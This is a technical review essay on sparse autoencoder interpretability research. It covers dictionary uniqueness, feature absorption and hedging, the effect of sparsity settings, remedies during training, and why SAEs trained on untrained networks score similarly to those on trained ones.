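An agreed dictionary also doesn't settle which of its concepts are present on a given input. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) therefore require two training runs to agree on the latents' activations as well as their directions, up to the order and sign of the latents. They prove that for some dictionaries, every sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the model's activations just as accurately but makes different latents fire on some inputs. The dictionary with directions for cat, car and car−cat has the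 same weakness. Checking the restricted isometry property for every group of latents is infeasible, so they check a weaker version only for pairs of active sets that occur in the data. They show that dictionaries satisfying this weaker version have nearly unique latent activations on that kind of data, and the dictionaries they trained approximately satisfy it. The guarantee doesn't extend to inputs that activate unfamiliar combinations of latents.

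### The shape of a concept

Even if every run agreed, the result might reflect what one type of SAE can find. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that each SAE design assumes concepts have a particular geometry. A ReLU latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else, as Zhang and colleagues also proved. In a TopK SAE, a latent fires only if its value is among the $k$ largest, so its boundary depends on the other latents and can have a more complicated shape. But every input gets the same number of active latents, as if every concept had the same number of dimensions.

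Hindupur and colleagues tested both assumptions on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. One cluster could not be separated from the others by a flat boundary, and no ReLU latent matched it with an F1 above 0.5. They also made five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only if $k$ exceeded its number of dimensions, so a $k$ just large enough for the simplest cluster was too small for the others. They then built an SAE called SpaDE, in which latents compete according to how close the activation is to each one's landmark point. One SpaDE latent perfectly matched the cluster that a flat boundary could not separate. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE latents perfectly matched the parts of speech.

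These tests somewhat favour SpaDE because the concepts were mutually exclusive clusters, which suit a method based on distance. A sentence about a red car in Paris belongs to more than one cluster. Hindupur and colleagues' main conclusion is that no single design, including SpaDE, will be best in general.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a similar choice between treating concepts as directions and as points. Suppose a network places the days of the week around a circle. An SAE could describe the circle with a few directions that span its plane. A method based on points could place points around the circle and describe each activation as a mixture of nearby ones. Both could cover the circle well but produce different lists of concepts, with axes for the SAE and possibly days for the other method.

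A network could still have one true set of concepts that only some designs can find. But any proof that the set is unique must assume a geometry, and the proof by Peng and colleagues assumes that concepts are directions.

### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues start from a single postulate. Let $f(x)$ be the vector that a model produces for a text $x$. They assume that there are $M$ directions $\mathbf{a}_1,\dots,\mathbf{a}_M$ such that, for every text,

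$$f(x)=z_1(x)\,\mathbf{a}_1+z_2(x)\,\mathbf{a}_2+\dots+z_M(x)\,\mathbf{a}_M$$

The strengths $z_i(x)$ are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are nonzero for each text. The directions must also satisfy the lower restricted isometry property, so that $f(x)$ determines the strengths. These directions and their strengths are the atoms.

The uniqueness theorem compares this dictionary with any other that reproduces $f$ exactly, has $m$ entries and uses at most $k$ at a time. Provided that the texts are varied enough, the other dictionary must be identical, apart from the order of its entries, if any of these holds:

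- $m=M$ and $k=K$
- $k<K$
- $m<M$ and $k<2K$

So no exact dictionary can use fewer than $K$ entries at a time, and one with fewer than $M$ entries in total must sometimes use at least $2K$ at once. If $K$ were 32, leaving out a single atom would require at least 64 entries for some text. A dictionary with more than $M$ entries can also be exact, because anyone can add useless ones. The theorem therefore identifies the most economical description, which is close to what supporters of the set view mean by a good set.

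The theorem has been proved and verified in the proof assistant Lean, so the open question is whether its assumptions hold. "Varied enough" is a strong condition, because it requires every combination of $K$ atoms to occur, with strengths that vary independently. The coloured shapes don't meet it, since red never occurs with blue and the strengths never change. The nine latents can therefore represent them with one active latent, where the six directions need two, without contradicting the theorem. Real concepts don't combine freely either, since any text that mentions a bird also mentions an animal.

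With such hierarchies, some of the uniqueness disappears. If $\mathbf{a}$ is the direction for animals and $\mathbf{b}$ the one for birds, then for any positive number $s$,

$$z_a\mathbf{a}+z_b\mathbf{b}=(z_a+s z_b)\,\mathbf{a}+z_b\,(\mathbf{b}-s\mathbf{a})$$

Both sides give the same activation, and the two latents fire on the same texts, so a description of when the bird latent fires is correct whatever $s$ is. But adding $\mathbf{b}$ to the activations could have a different effect from adding $\mathbf{b}-s\mathbf{a}$, so researchers who steer with the latent still have to choose a value of $s$.

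### What a partial dictionary recovers

Nobody has an exact dictionary, so the theory needs a second result, the recovery principle. Number the atoms from most to least common, let $p_i$ be the share of texts in the SAE's training data on which atom $i$ is active, and add up the shares for every atom after the first $m$:

$$T(m)=p_{m+1}+p_{m+2}+\dots+p_M$$

Take a dictionary with only $m$ entries that uses at most $K$ at a time and has an error within a constant factor of the best possible. If the data are suitably varied, this dictionary approximately recovers every atom for which

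$$p_i\geq C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. A dictionary that is far too small therefore still contains the most common atoms, and a larger one keeps them and adds rarer ones.

Intuitively, someone with a small vocabulary would do better to keep the ordinary words they need most than to coin compounds like "sidewalktree", and would still want the ordinary words after learning more. People with different daily lives would need different rare words but many of the same common ones.

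The formal guarantee is modest. If the $i$th most common atom had a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered would grow with the square root of the dictionary size $m$, so a dictionary 32 times as large would guarantee fewer than six times as many. SAEs recovered many more atoms than this in simulations, but the researchers had created the atoms in those simulations.

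### Three tests on embedding models

The theory predicts that latents should persist as dictionaries grow, that dictionaries trained on different data should overlap, and that large dictionaries should contain both broad concepts and their subdivisions. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on about 90 million vectors from each of the two embedding models they used to study feature splitting, Gemini Embedding 2 and Nemotron.

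A latent counted as persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary. In a mid-sized dictionary of 4,096 latents, 73% persisted in all five larger ones for Gemini and 69% did for Nemotron. The rates were lower at other sizes. With 32,768 latents, only 48% persisted for Gemini and 39% for Nemotron, even though there were just two larger dictionaries to match.

A test of overlap compared SAE dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on different sets of texts, for example with and without material from Wikipedia. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for PCA. This answers the worry about PCA better than agreement between seeds does, because PCA's directions changed with the data while many of the SAE's did not. But PCA is not a very demanding baseline, because when two principal components explain similar amounts of variance, a small change in the data can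 rotate them into each other.

The third test used known hierarchies, such as letters and two-letter prefixes, continents and countries, and the ranks of biological classification. At every level, the best single latent matched its concept most closely, on average, in one of the two largest dictionaries. Some parent concepts, such as words beginning with "a", were lost in mid-sized dictionaries but reappeared in larger ones.

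Peng and colleagues explain the temporary loss with "molecules", latents that mix several atoms. Suppose a model has atoms for pets, cats and dogs. An SAE with only one latent for all three mixes them into a latent that fires on every pet. With two latents, it learns pet+cat and pet+dog, and no latent fires on both animals. With three, it can learn each atom separately. One latent in the 4,096-entry Gemini dictionary responds to the word "transform", electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. The largest dictionary has a separate latent for each.

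This could also explain the "Einstein" latent, which might be a molecule that formed because the SAE could use only about 42 latents at a time. Peng and colleagues raised this limit from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. The two studies may therefore differ more in how they trained their SAEs than in what they imply about the network.

### How far the tests support the theory

The most obvious weakness is the matching threshold, because a cosine similarity of 0.7 is too low to distinguish an atom from a molecule. If "tree" and "sidewalk" are perpendicular directions of equal length, an equal mixture of the two has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}\approx 0.707$ with each, so "sidewalktree" would count as a match for "tree". Two perpendicular directions could also match the same latent. The threshold does rule out chance matches, since the best of 16,384 random directions in a space of 3,072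 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.08.

Peng and colleagues repeated the comparisons using a stricter rule that counts a pair only if neither member has another match above the threshold. "Sidewalktree" would fail this test if the other dictionary contained both words. The overlap between dictionaries trained on different data hardly changed, at 25–57%, so such mixtures probably don't account for much of it. They could account for some, because an equal mixture would still pass if the other dictionary contained only one of the two words.

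The choice of $k$ is harder to settle. The recovery principle assumes that every dictionary uses the same number of entries at a time, but in the main tests $k$ increased with width. When the researchers fixed $k$ at 128 for three smaller sizes, persistence fell in five of six cases, including from 73% to 59% for the 4,096-entry Gemini dictionary. The same change had kept the "a" concept from temporarily disappearing. So fixing $k$ can help with one prediction and hurt another, and nobody knows the true $K$, if there is one.

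The tests also can't establish the postulate, because other theories could make the same predictions. Common patterns in text would strongly push any SAE to learn certain directions, whether or not the model builds its representations from atoms. What the dictionaries contained also depended on the text the researchers embedded. The researchers could reliably detect a city's continent only when they embedded a question such as "what continent is Paris in" instead of the city's name. If the question makes the model represent the continent, a full set of concepts would have to cover every question someone might ask.

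Embedding models may also be a favourable case. Their single vector per text is usually for searching or comparing texts, whereas a chat model has a vector for every token at every layer that later layers compute with. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the natural next test. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) provides some evidence from another kind of network, comparing SAEs of different widths on models of chemical structures. In the first layer, the best matches had an average similarity of 0.94. In deeper layers the average was about 0.90, but only 55–65% of features met a strict standard for recovery.

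### Frequent and rare features

If the atomic theory is roughly right, researchers can judge whether a common feature is a good unit long before they have the full set. They would train several dictionaries with different widths, data and seeds, and check whether the feature recurs. In the larger embedding dictionaries, more common latents tended to persist. A randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent latents recurred in every run, but that many orphans fired more often than the average shared latent.

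Gerasimov and colleagues used such a check to build a new dictionary. They pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept those most likely to recur. After brief further training, the dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

Rare features are harder to judge. Under the theory, a dictionary may miss a rare concept or mix it with its neighbours, so its failure to recur is weak evidence about whether the network represents it. A larger dictionary or different training data might help, the latter because the recovery principle depends on how common an atom is in the texts used to train the SAE. Researchers interested in jailbreaks could train on data with many jailbreaks, although they would have to know in advance what to look for.

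The Golden Gate Bridge latent may be a case of this kind. Templeton and colleagues found latents with similar directions for Alcatraz and other San Francisco landmarks. Peng and colleagues suggest that such neighbours are molecules that share an atom for the region, because the sparsity penalty was too high. In their dictionaries, the typical similarity between latents for "a" prefixes fell from 0.14 to 0.01 as the width rose from 32,768 to 131,072 and $k$ doubled. If they are right, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" can accurately describe when the latent fires strongly, even though the latent's direction also includes a component for San Francisco.

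## Do missing concepts change what a found feature means?

The other latents in a dictionary can affect both a latent's direction and when it fires. The latent's label can therefore be wrong even if it fits every example anyone has checked.

### A latent that skips one word

Suppose a text contains 1,000 words beginning with S, and 50 of them are the word "short". The dictionary has a latent for "short". Another latent fires on the remaining 950 S words and on nothing else, so a researcher labels it "begins with S". As a detector of S words, it has 100% precision and 95% recall.

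This latent fires on every S word except one, which it always misses, so its 95% sensitivity doesn't reflect random noise. A test built from the examples it fires on can't reveal the exception. Those examples all begin with S, so they give an explainer model no evidence of an exception and a judge no evidence against the label.

Inactive examples help only a little. If the text has 10,000 words, the latent is inactive on 9,050 of them, and about one in 180 of those is "short". A random sample of 100 inactive words has roughly a 43% chance of including "short". If it does, the judge will probably make one mistake in a test of 200 words, which would look like an ordinary slip.

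### How absorption lowers the penalty

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure absorption and explained why training an SAE produces it:

1. Whenever the network represents "short", it also represents "begins with S". If each concept has its own latent, both latents have to fire on "short".
2. Training can add the S direction to the decoder column of the "short" latent, which then rebuilds both concepts by itself.
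3. The S latent is now unnecessary on "short", and its encoder learns to give zero there.
4. One latent fires where two fired before. The reconstruction is just as accurate, and L0 is lower.

In the invented text, the two latents would fire 1,050 times on S words without absorption and 1,000 times with it.

The same argument works for any degree of absorption. Let $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{h}$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "begins with S" and "short", and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The encoder and decoder directions of the two latents are

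$$\mathbf{w}_S=\mathbf{s}-\delta\mathbf{h},\quad \mathbf{d}_S=\mathbf{s},\qquad \mathbf{w}_{short}=\mathbf{h},\quad \mathbf{d}_{short}=\mathbf{h}+\delta\mathbf{s}$$

On the word "short", the activation vector is $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{h}$. The S latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the "short" latent at 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{s}+(\mathbf{h}+\delta\mathbf{s})=\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{h}$$

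This is exact for any $\delta$, but the total activity is $2-\delta$, so a penalty on activity favours full absorption. The penalty that Templeton and colleagues used also depends on the length of each decoder column. For "short", that penalty is $(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, so it still favours absorption, but less strongly.

Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a small SAE on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, each got a clean latent. When one feature could occur only with another, more general one, the general latent stopped firing wherever the specific feature was present. A looser hierarchy still caused partial absorption. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired when both were present, but at a strength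 of 0.67 instead of 1. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, where it leaves more of the fixed number of active latents for other features.

### First letters in Gemma 2

To test for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples, such as "mirth has the first letter: M", and then a new word whose first letter it had to give. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the new word and picked the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. They used SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. In every SAE, the chosen latents did worse than the probes at identifying first letters.

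Latent 6510 in layer 3 seems to detect an initial S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, fires instead.

Latent 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. When the researchers switched off latents one at a time, removing latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than removing any other. The effect disappeared when they repeated the experiment with the S component taken out of latent 1085. The model was therefore using the first-letter information in this latent, which a researcher would not have guessed from the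 label "short".

To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but that did not activate any of the main latents for the letter. They counted a token as a case of absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and its direction was somewhat similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified tokens that meet these criteria. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with more in wider and sparser SAEs.

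The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed concept or the main latent fires weakly. The rate also varies widely between models. For ordinary BatchTopK SAEs, Jin and colleagues found rates of about 19% in Gemma 2 2B and 15% in Llama 3 8B, but less than 1% in Qwen3-8B. They examined only one layer in each of the two larger models, so the difference might not hold at other layers.

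Absorption is different from harmless feature splitting. In one case of splitting, a Gemma Scope SAE has separate latents for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and with a capital "L". Each has a simple correct label, and a researcher who wants the letter in general can use both. Latent 6510 has no such label, because its exceptions depend on which words happened to get their own latents.

The exceptions in "begins with S, except 'short' and a few other words" come from the SAE, not the network. A supporter of the local view could reply that the description is still testable, but anyone who used the latent to study how the model handles first letters would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent those words as beginning with S.

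### Measuring sensitivity with new text

For most concepts, nobody can list every example the way they can list words beginning with S. A researcher could write examples from a latent's label, but if the latent didn't fire on them, the label might be inaccurate. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) avoids this problem by leaving out the label. For each latent, the researchers collect 15 short passages that activate it, and GPT-4.1-mini writes ten similar passages. For a latent that fires on watermelons, the new passages include a list of sorbet ingredients and one about a watermelon-eating competition. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires.

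They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Among the latents they could test, 1,347 had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 (just under 2%) fired on at most a fifth. Most latents with good scores were therefore fairly sensitive, but the score was a poor guide to which ones, since its correlation with sensitivity was only 0.24.

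The failures could have come from bad writing by the model that generated the passages, so the researchers had people compare new passages with the originals without knowing which were which. The raters judged 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. Bad writing therefore explains few of the failures.

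Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues controlled for how often latents fire, and it appeared in all seven SAE designs they tried. At a given width, SAEs with more latents active at once were more sensitive. Absorption would produce both patterns, but we can't tell from the sensitivity scores alone how many of the failures it caused.

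These averages leave out 51% of the latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one. The researchers excluded latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 passages from two million tokens, or that often stopped firing on shortened versions of the passages. The results therefore describe fairly common latents with simple triggers, and the excluded ones could be better or worse.

The method would also often fail to reveal that the invented S latent misses "short". If the writing model used "short" as often as the text does, ten new S words would have about a 40% chance of including it. The real chance is probably lower, because the model is imitating examples that never contain "short". Generated text is good at exposing a latent that misses many ordinary cases, but much less so when the latent always misses the same rare case.

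### When the dictionary has no latent for a concept

In absorption, the dictionary has latents for both the general concept and the specific one. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that when the dictionary has room for only one of these latents, that latent often mixes in part of the missing concept. They call this hedging.

In one of their examples, concept A occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with concept B on another 10%, and B never occurs without A. The SAE has a single latent, which uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. If A and B are perpendicular directions of length 1 and the latent points at an angle $\theta$ from A towards B, the average squared error is

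$$0.3\sin^2\theta+0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

A latent that points exactly along A has an error of 0.100. The error is lowest, at 0.070, when the latent tilts about 17 degrees towards B. The tilted latent reconstructs A slightly inaccurately every time, but its error is smaller when B is present. Tightening the sparsity limit doesn't prevent the tilt, because the latent fires on the same inputs with or without it.

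The tilt also makes this latent fire about 30% more strongly when B is present, so its strongest examples will mostly contain both concepts. A researcher who looks only at those examples could easily label it "B".

Hedging can also occur between concepts that don't form a hierarchy. If A and B are positively correlated, the latent for A can pick up some of B, although a strong enough sparsity penalty sometimes prevents it. If A and B tend not to occur together, the latent picks up a negative amount of B, and the penalty doesn't prevent this. When A and B occurred independently, the latent learned A without any of B.

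To look for hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on Gemma 2 2B, added one more latent, and continued training. The new latent learned to fire on links to CSS files, which set the appearance of web pages. They then compared the old latents with those in a copy of the SAE that had received the same extra training without the added latent. A latent for "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in links to CSS files, had lost the largest component of the new latent's direction, so it had apparently been carrying part of the missing concept.

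Adding a fog latent to a dictionary that had none could change the bridge latent's direction if the bridge and fog tend to appear together in the training text, or tend not to. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" might fit equally well before and after, but steering with the latent would add a different mixture of concepts.

The researchers also added 64 latents at a time to SAEs of many widths and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would explain. The movement was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it never reached zero, even with 65,536 latents. Making an SAE narrower to reduce absorption would therefore increase hedging.

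### Allowing too few active latents

A dictionary can have room for every concept and still mix them if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made artificial data with five features, an average of two active per input. An SAE that could use two latents per input learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE with the correct features but allowed it only 1.8 latents on average, and training moved it away from them. One feature was correlated with each of the other four, and the latents for those four all picked up some of it.

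A larger experiment had 50 features, with 11 active on average. When the SAE could use only five latents at a time, every latent became a mixture of features. When it could use 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. Negative correlations can also cause mixing. A latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together. Pushing a model along that latent would also push it away from Harry Potter, which a reader couldn't tell from the label.

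A researcher who compared the two dictionaries by reconstruction error at the same L0 would choose the wrong one. With five latents allowed, the mixed dictionary had an average squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that below the true L0, small changes towards a mixture always reduce the correct dictionary's error, so more training can't solve the problem.

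They suggest checking the average similarity between all pairs of decoder directions, ignoring signs:

$$c_{dec}=\frac{2}{F(F-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\right|$$

If many latents contain pieces of the same concepts, their directions will be more alike. In the artificial data, the average similarity between directions was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, near the L0 at which probes on a few latents worked best. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100. If this similarity is a reliable sign of mixing, latents that mix concepts are common in the dictionaries researchers use.

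I would treat the figure of 200 as a rough guide. Some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range, and the best F1 scores in the first-letter study came at an L0 between about 25 and 100. The best L0 also varied by letter. There may be no single L0 that suits every latent, since concepts differ in how often they occur and how strongly the network represents them.

Penalising active latents heavily can also make it worthwhile to drop specific concepts altogether. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as apple, banana and pear, each represented as a shared fruit direction of length 1 plus a distinct part of length $\alpha$. If $k$ members are present and each active latent costs $\lambda$, then using a latent for each costs $\lambda k$. Using one fruit latent costs $\lambda+\alpha^2k$, because it leaves out the distinct parts. The single latent is cheaper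 when

$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two fruits and 0.375 for three. The paper also calls this outcome absorption, but here the SAE keeps the general latent and loses the specific ones. Trained SAEs roughly matched the prediction on artificial data. The evidence from Pythia-160M is less direct because it concerns how similar decoder directions are to general and specific concepts.

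### Training methods that reduce the errors

Matryoshka SAEs were an early remedy for absorption. Their small inner dictionaries must reconstruct the activations on their own, so a general latent in an inner dictionary can't rely on a specific latent outside it to cover the cases it misses. But the inner dictionaries are narrow, which causes hedging. Hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so *Feature Hedging* proposes weighting the inner dictionaries to make the two effects roughly cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each inner dictionary about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores over both ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs. However, a single set of weights can't balance the two effects for every latent.

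Jin and colleagues trace absorption to the fact that ordinary sparsity penalties consider one input at a time. Their method, consistency regularization, looks at a whole batch. For each latent $i$, it finds the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and adds a penalty proportional to

$$\rho_{ij}^2\left(\|\mathbf{z}_i\|_2+\|\mathbf{z}_j\|_2\right)$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions (or zero if it is negative) and $\mathbf{z}_i$ lists latent $i$'s activations across the batch.

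Without absorption, a batch with 100 S words, five of them "short", makes the S latent fire 100 times and the "short" latent five times, all at strength 1. With full absorption, the S latent fires 95 times at strength 1, and the "short" latent fires five times at $\sqrt2$ if its decoder column has length 1. The total activity falls from 105 to about 102, so an ordinary penalty on total activity favours absorption. But the sum of the lengths of the two latents' activation vectors rises from $\sqrt{100}+\sqrt5\approx12.2$ to $\sqrt{95}+\sqrt{10}\approx12.9$. The factor $\rho_{ij}^2$ strengthens this effect because it is 0 when the decoder directions are perpendicular and 0.5 after full absorption. It also keeps the penalty from merging unrelated latents.

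The results below are averages over five training runs on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. OrtSAE directly penalises similar decoder directions. The last column measures how well the model still predicts when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Training method | Absorption rate | Interpretability score | Predictions preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
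| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 0.931 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| BatchTopK with consistency regularization | 6.6% | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 0.931 | 0.960 |

Consistency regularization removed about two-thirds of the absorption without worsening reconstruction. Its advantage over OrtSAE was within measurement uncertainty. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption but preserved the model's predictions slightly less well. Jin and colleagues warn that their penalty might suppress a real distinction between two concepts whose directions are similar.

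The interpretability score hardly differed across the four methods, although the absorption rate differed by a factor of five. This is partly because the score comes from 128 randomly chosen latents, and the absorption rate from latents for the 26 letters. But the usual test would be poor at detecting absorption even in the letter latents, because it takes its positive examples from inputs on which the latent fires. A researcher choosing among the methods by interpretability score would have no reason to prefer the ones with less absorption.

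Other remedies change the data or the training schedule. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) replaces random tokens with a fixed string during training to disrupt the co-occurrence patterns that absorption depends on. It reports less absorption on both Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. For mixtures caused by a low L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an artificial SAE learned the correct features if it began with too many active latents and gradually came down to the right number, but never fully recovered if it began with too few.

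### What a test of one latent can find

A researcher can find the gap in the S latent by testing it on S words from an English dictionary, without examining any other latent. The same is true of any missed case that someone thinks to try.

Thinking of the right cases is harder for a concept such as harmful requests. A latent with that label might be silent on one kind of request that has its own latent, and a monitor built on it would miss all requests of that kind. Here the rest of the dictionary can suggest where to look. In the simple model of absorption, the decoder directions of the general and specific latents overlap, but the general latent's encoder doesn't respond to the specific latent's direction:

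$$\mathbf{d}_S\cdot\mathbf{d}_{short}=\delta,\qquad \mathbf{w}_S\cdot\mathbf{d}_{short}=\delta-\delta=0$$

A researcher could search the dictionary for latents that show this pattern with the general latent, then test the general latent on texts that activate those latents. The search uses the other latents' weights but not their labels. Chanin and colleagues suggest that such an asymmetry might reveal absorption, but caution that it could have other causes.

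Explaining a gap also requires examining other latents. A probe can show that the model still represents the first letter of "short", but showing that latent 1085 carries this information requires an experiment on that latent.

Hedging is harder to detect because the concept that causes it has no latent to examine. A researcher who already suspected that the "rel" latent carried part of the CSS concept could compare its strength on "rel" attributes with and without CSS files. Otherwise, the researcher would have to add latents and check whether the existing ones change. A high average similarity between decoder directions can indicate that mixing is widespread, but it doesn't identify which latents are mixtures or what they contain.

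## Do good scores show that a feature is real?

Absorption and hedging distort latents for concepts that the network does represent. More basically, a latent with a good label and a good score might correspond to nothing the network uses. It might describe a pattern in the data, or its score might be an artifact of the method used to find or test it.

### A latent for giraffes

A hypothetical sixty-layer network draws whatever animal a user names. The first thirty layers turn the name into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the last thirty draw a shape from those numbers. A researcher trains an SAE on activations from the second half, using requests for many animals. Each animal has its own typical values for the fifty numbers, so the SAE could easily learn one latent for "giraffe" and another for "elephant". A wider SAE might add a latent for "fat giraffe".

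The giraffe latent would do well on most of the usual tests. Its label would predict when it fires, and adding its direction could make the network draw a giraffe. It would even do well on description length. If the data contain 1,000 animals that never vary, and each strength takes 7 bits, sending one animal latent takes about 17 bits (10 to identify the animal and 7 for the latent's strength), while sending all fifty numbers takes 350.

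But the second half of the network computes with the fifty numbers, not with whole animals like giraffes. If someone sets those numbers to suit a unicorn, the network will draw one, even if it never saw one in training. Nobody could have predicted that from a dictionary of animals. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a forum post, describes the general problem as finding features of the activations, which explain their statistical structure, instead of features of the model, which its own computations use.

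One reply is that language models are less like this network than they seem. They do a huge number of different things, and any one text involves only a few. An SAE has to divide its latents among all of these tasks, so it may not have enough to give each of 1,000 animals its own latent when fifty latents firing together could represent them all. This argument gets weaker as dictionaries get wider. Another reply is that learning the patterns in text helps a network predict it, so a pattern in the data will often be a concept in the network too. That is plausible for most common patterns, but a researcher can't use it to determine whether a particular latent is an exception.

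### Dictionaries for untrained networks

To find out how much of a dictionary the data alone could produce, researchers can train SAEs on networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

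- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same kind of randomised model, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise instead of each token's embedding

They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with 64 latents per dimension and 32 active at a time. They then had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing.

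In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the randomised models' activations about as well as the trained model's, by several measures. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

A random network can produce these results because it treats the same token consistently. Suppose that an activation vector is $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}$, where the columns of $D$ are directions for tokens and only a few entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are nonzero. If a layer multiplies $\mathbf{x}$ by a random matrix $W$, the result is

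$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries are active, so an SAE can still find them. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random two-layer networks also preserved this kind of sparsity and sometimes increased it. The control removes this sparsity because it gives the same token a different vector each time.

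The size of the SAEs may explain why the gap was narrower in larger models. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The SAEs for the largest model had 262,144 latents, enough for several per token, while those for the smallest had 32,768.

One latent from a fully randomised model fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. The latent is picking out a string of letters, and the network has learned nothing. But the explainer model described the latent as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, so a reader who saw only that description would probably think the network had learned a fairly abstract concept.

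### What training adds

Several researchers attributed the similar scores to latents for single tokens. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that these latents are the easiest kind to describe, since the explainer only has to name the token. The commenter had also found a latent in a trained model that tracked position in the text, and argued that an SAE on a random network would not learn one like it.

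Heap and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. They calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models it stayed lower, and latents that fired on many different tokens tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well, and the average score did not show this difference.

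Earlier results also suggest that training adds a lot. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. They found latents for tokens such as "span" and "file", but could make little sense of most of the others. The automatic scores did separate this random model from its trained version. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that language may be unusual because its rare words already correspond to concepts. In chess, an important concept such as a knight fork is not necessarily rare.

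Repeated SAE training runs can also reveal the difference. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs in the same way on the trained GPT-2 and on a randomly initialised copy. The random copy had far fewer latents that reappeared in almost every run, across a wide range of similarity thresholds, not only 0.7. Descriptions of its latents could still have high detection scores. The researchers call the comparison a "dead salmon" control, after a brain-imaging study that seemed to find activity in a dead fish.

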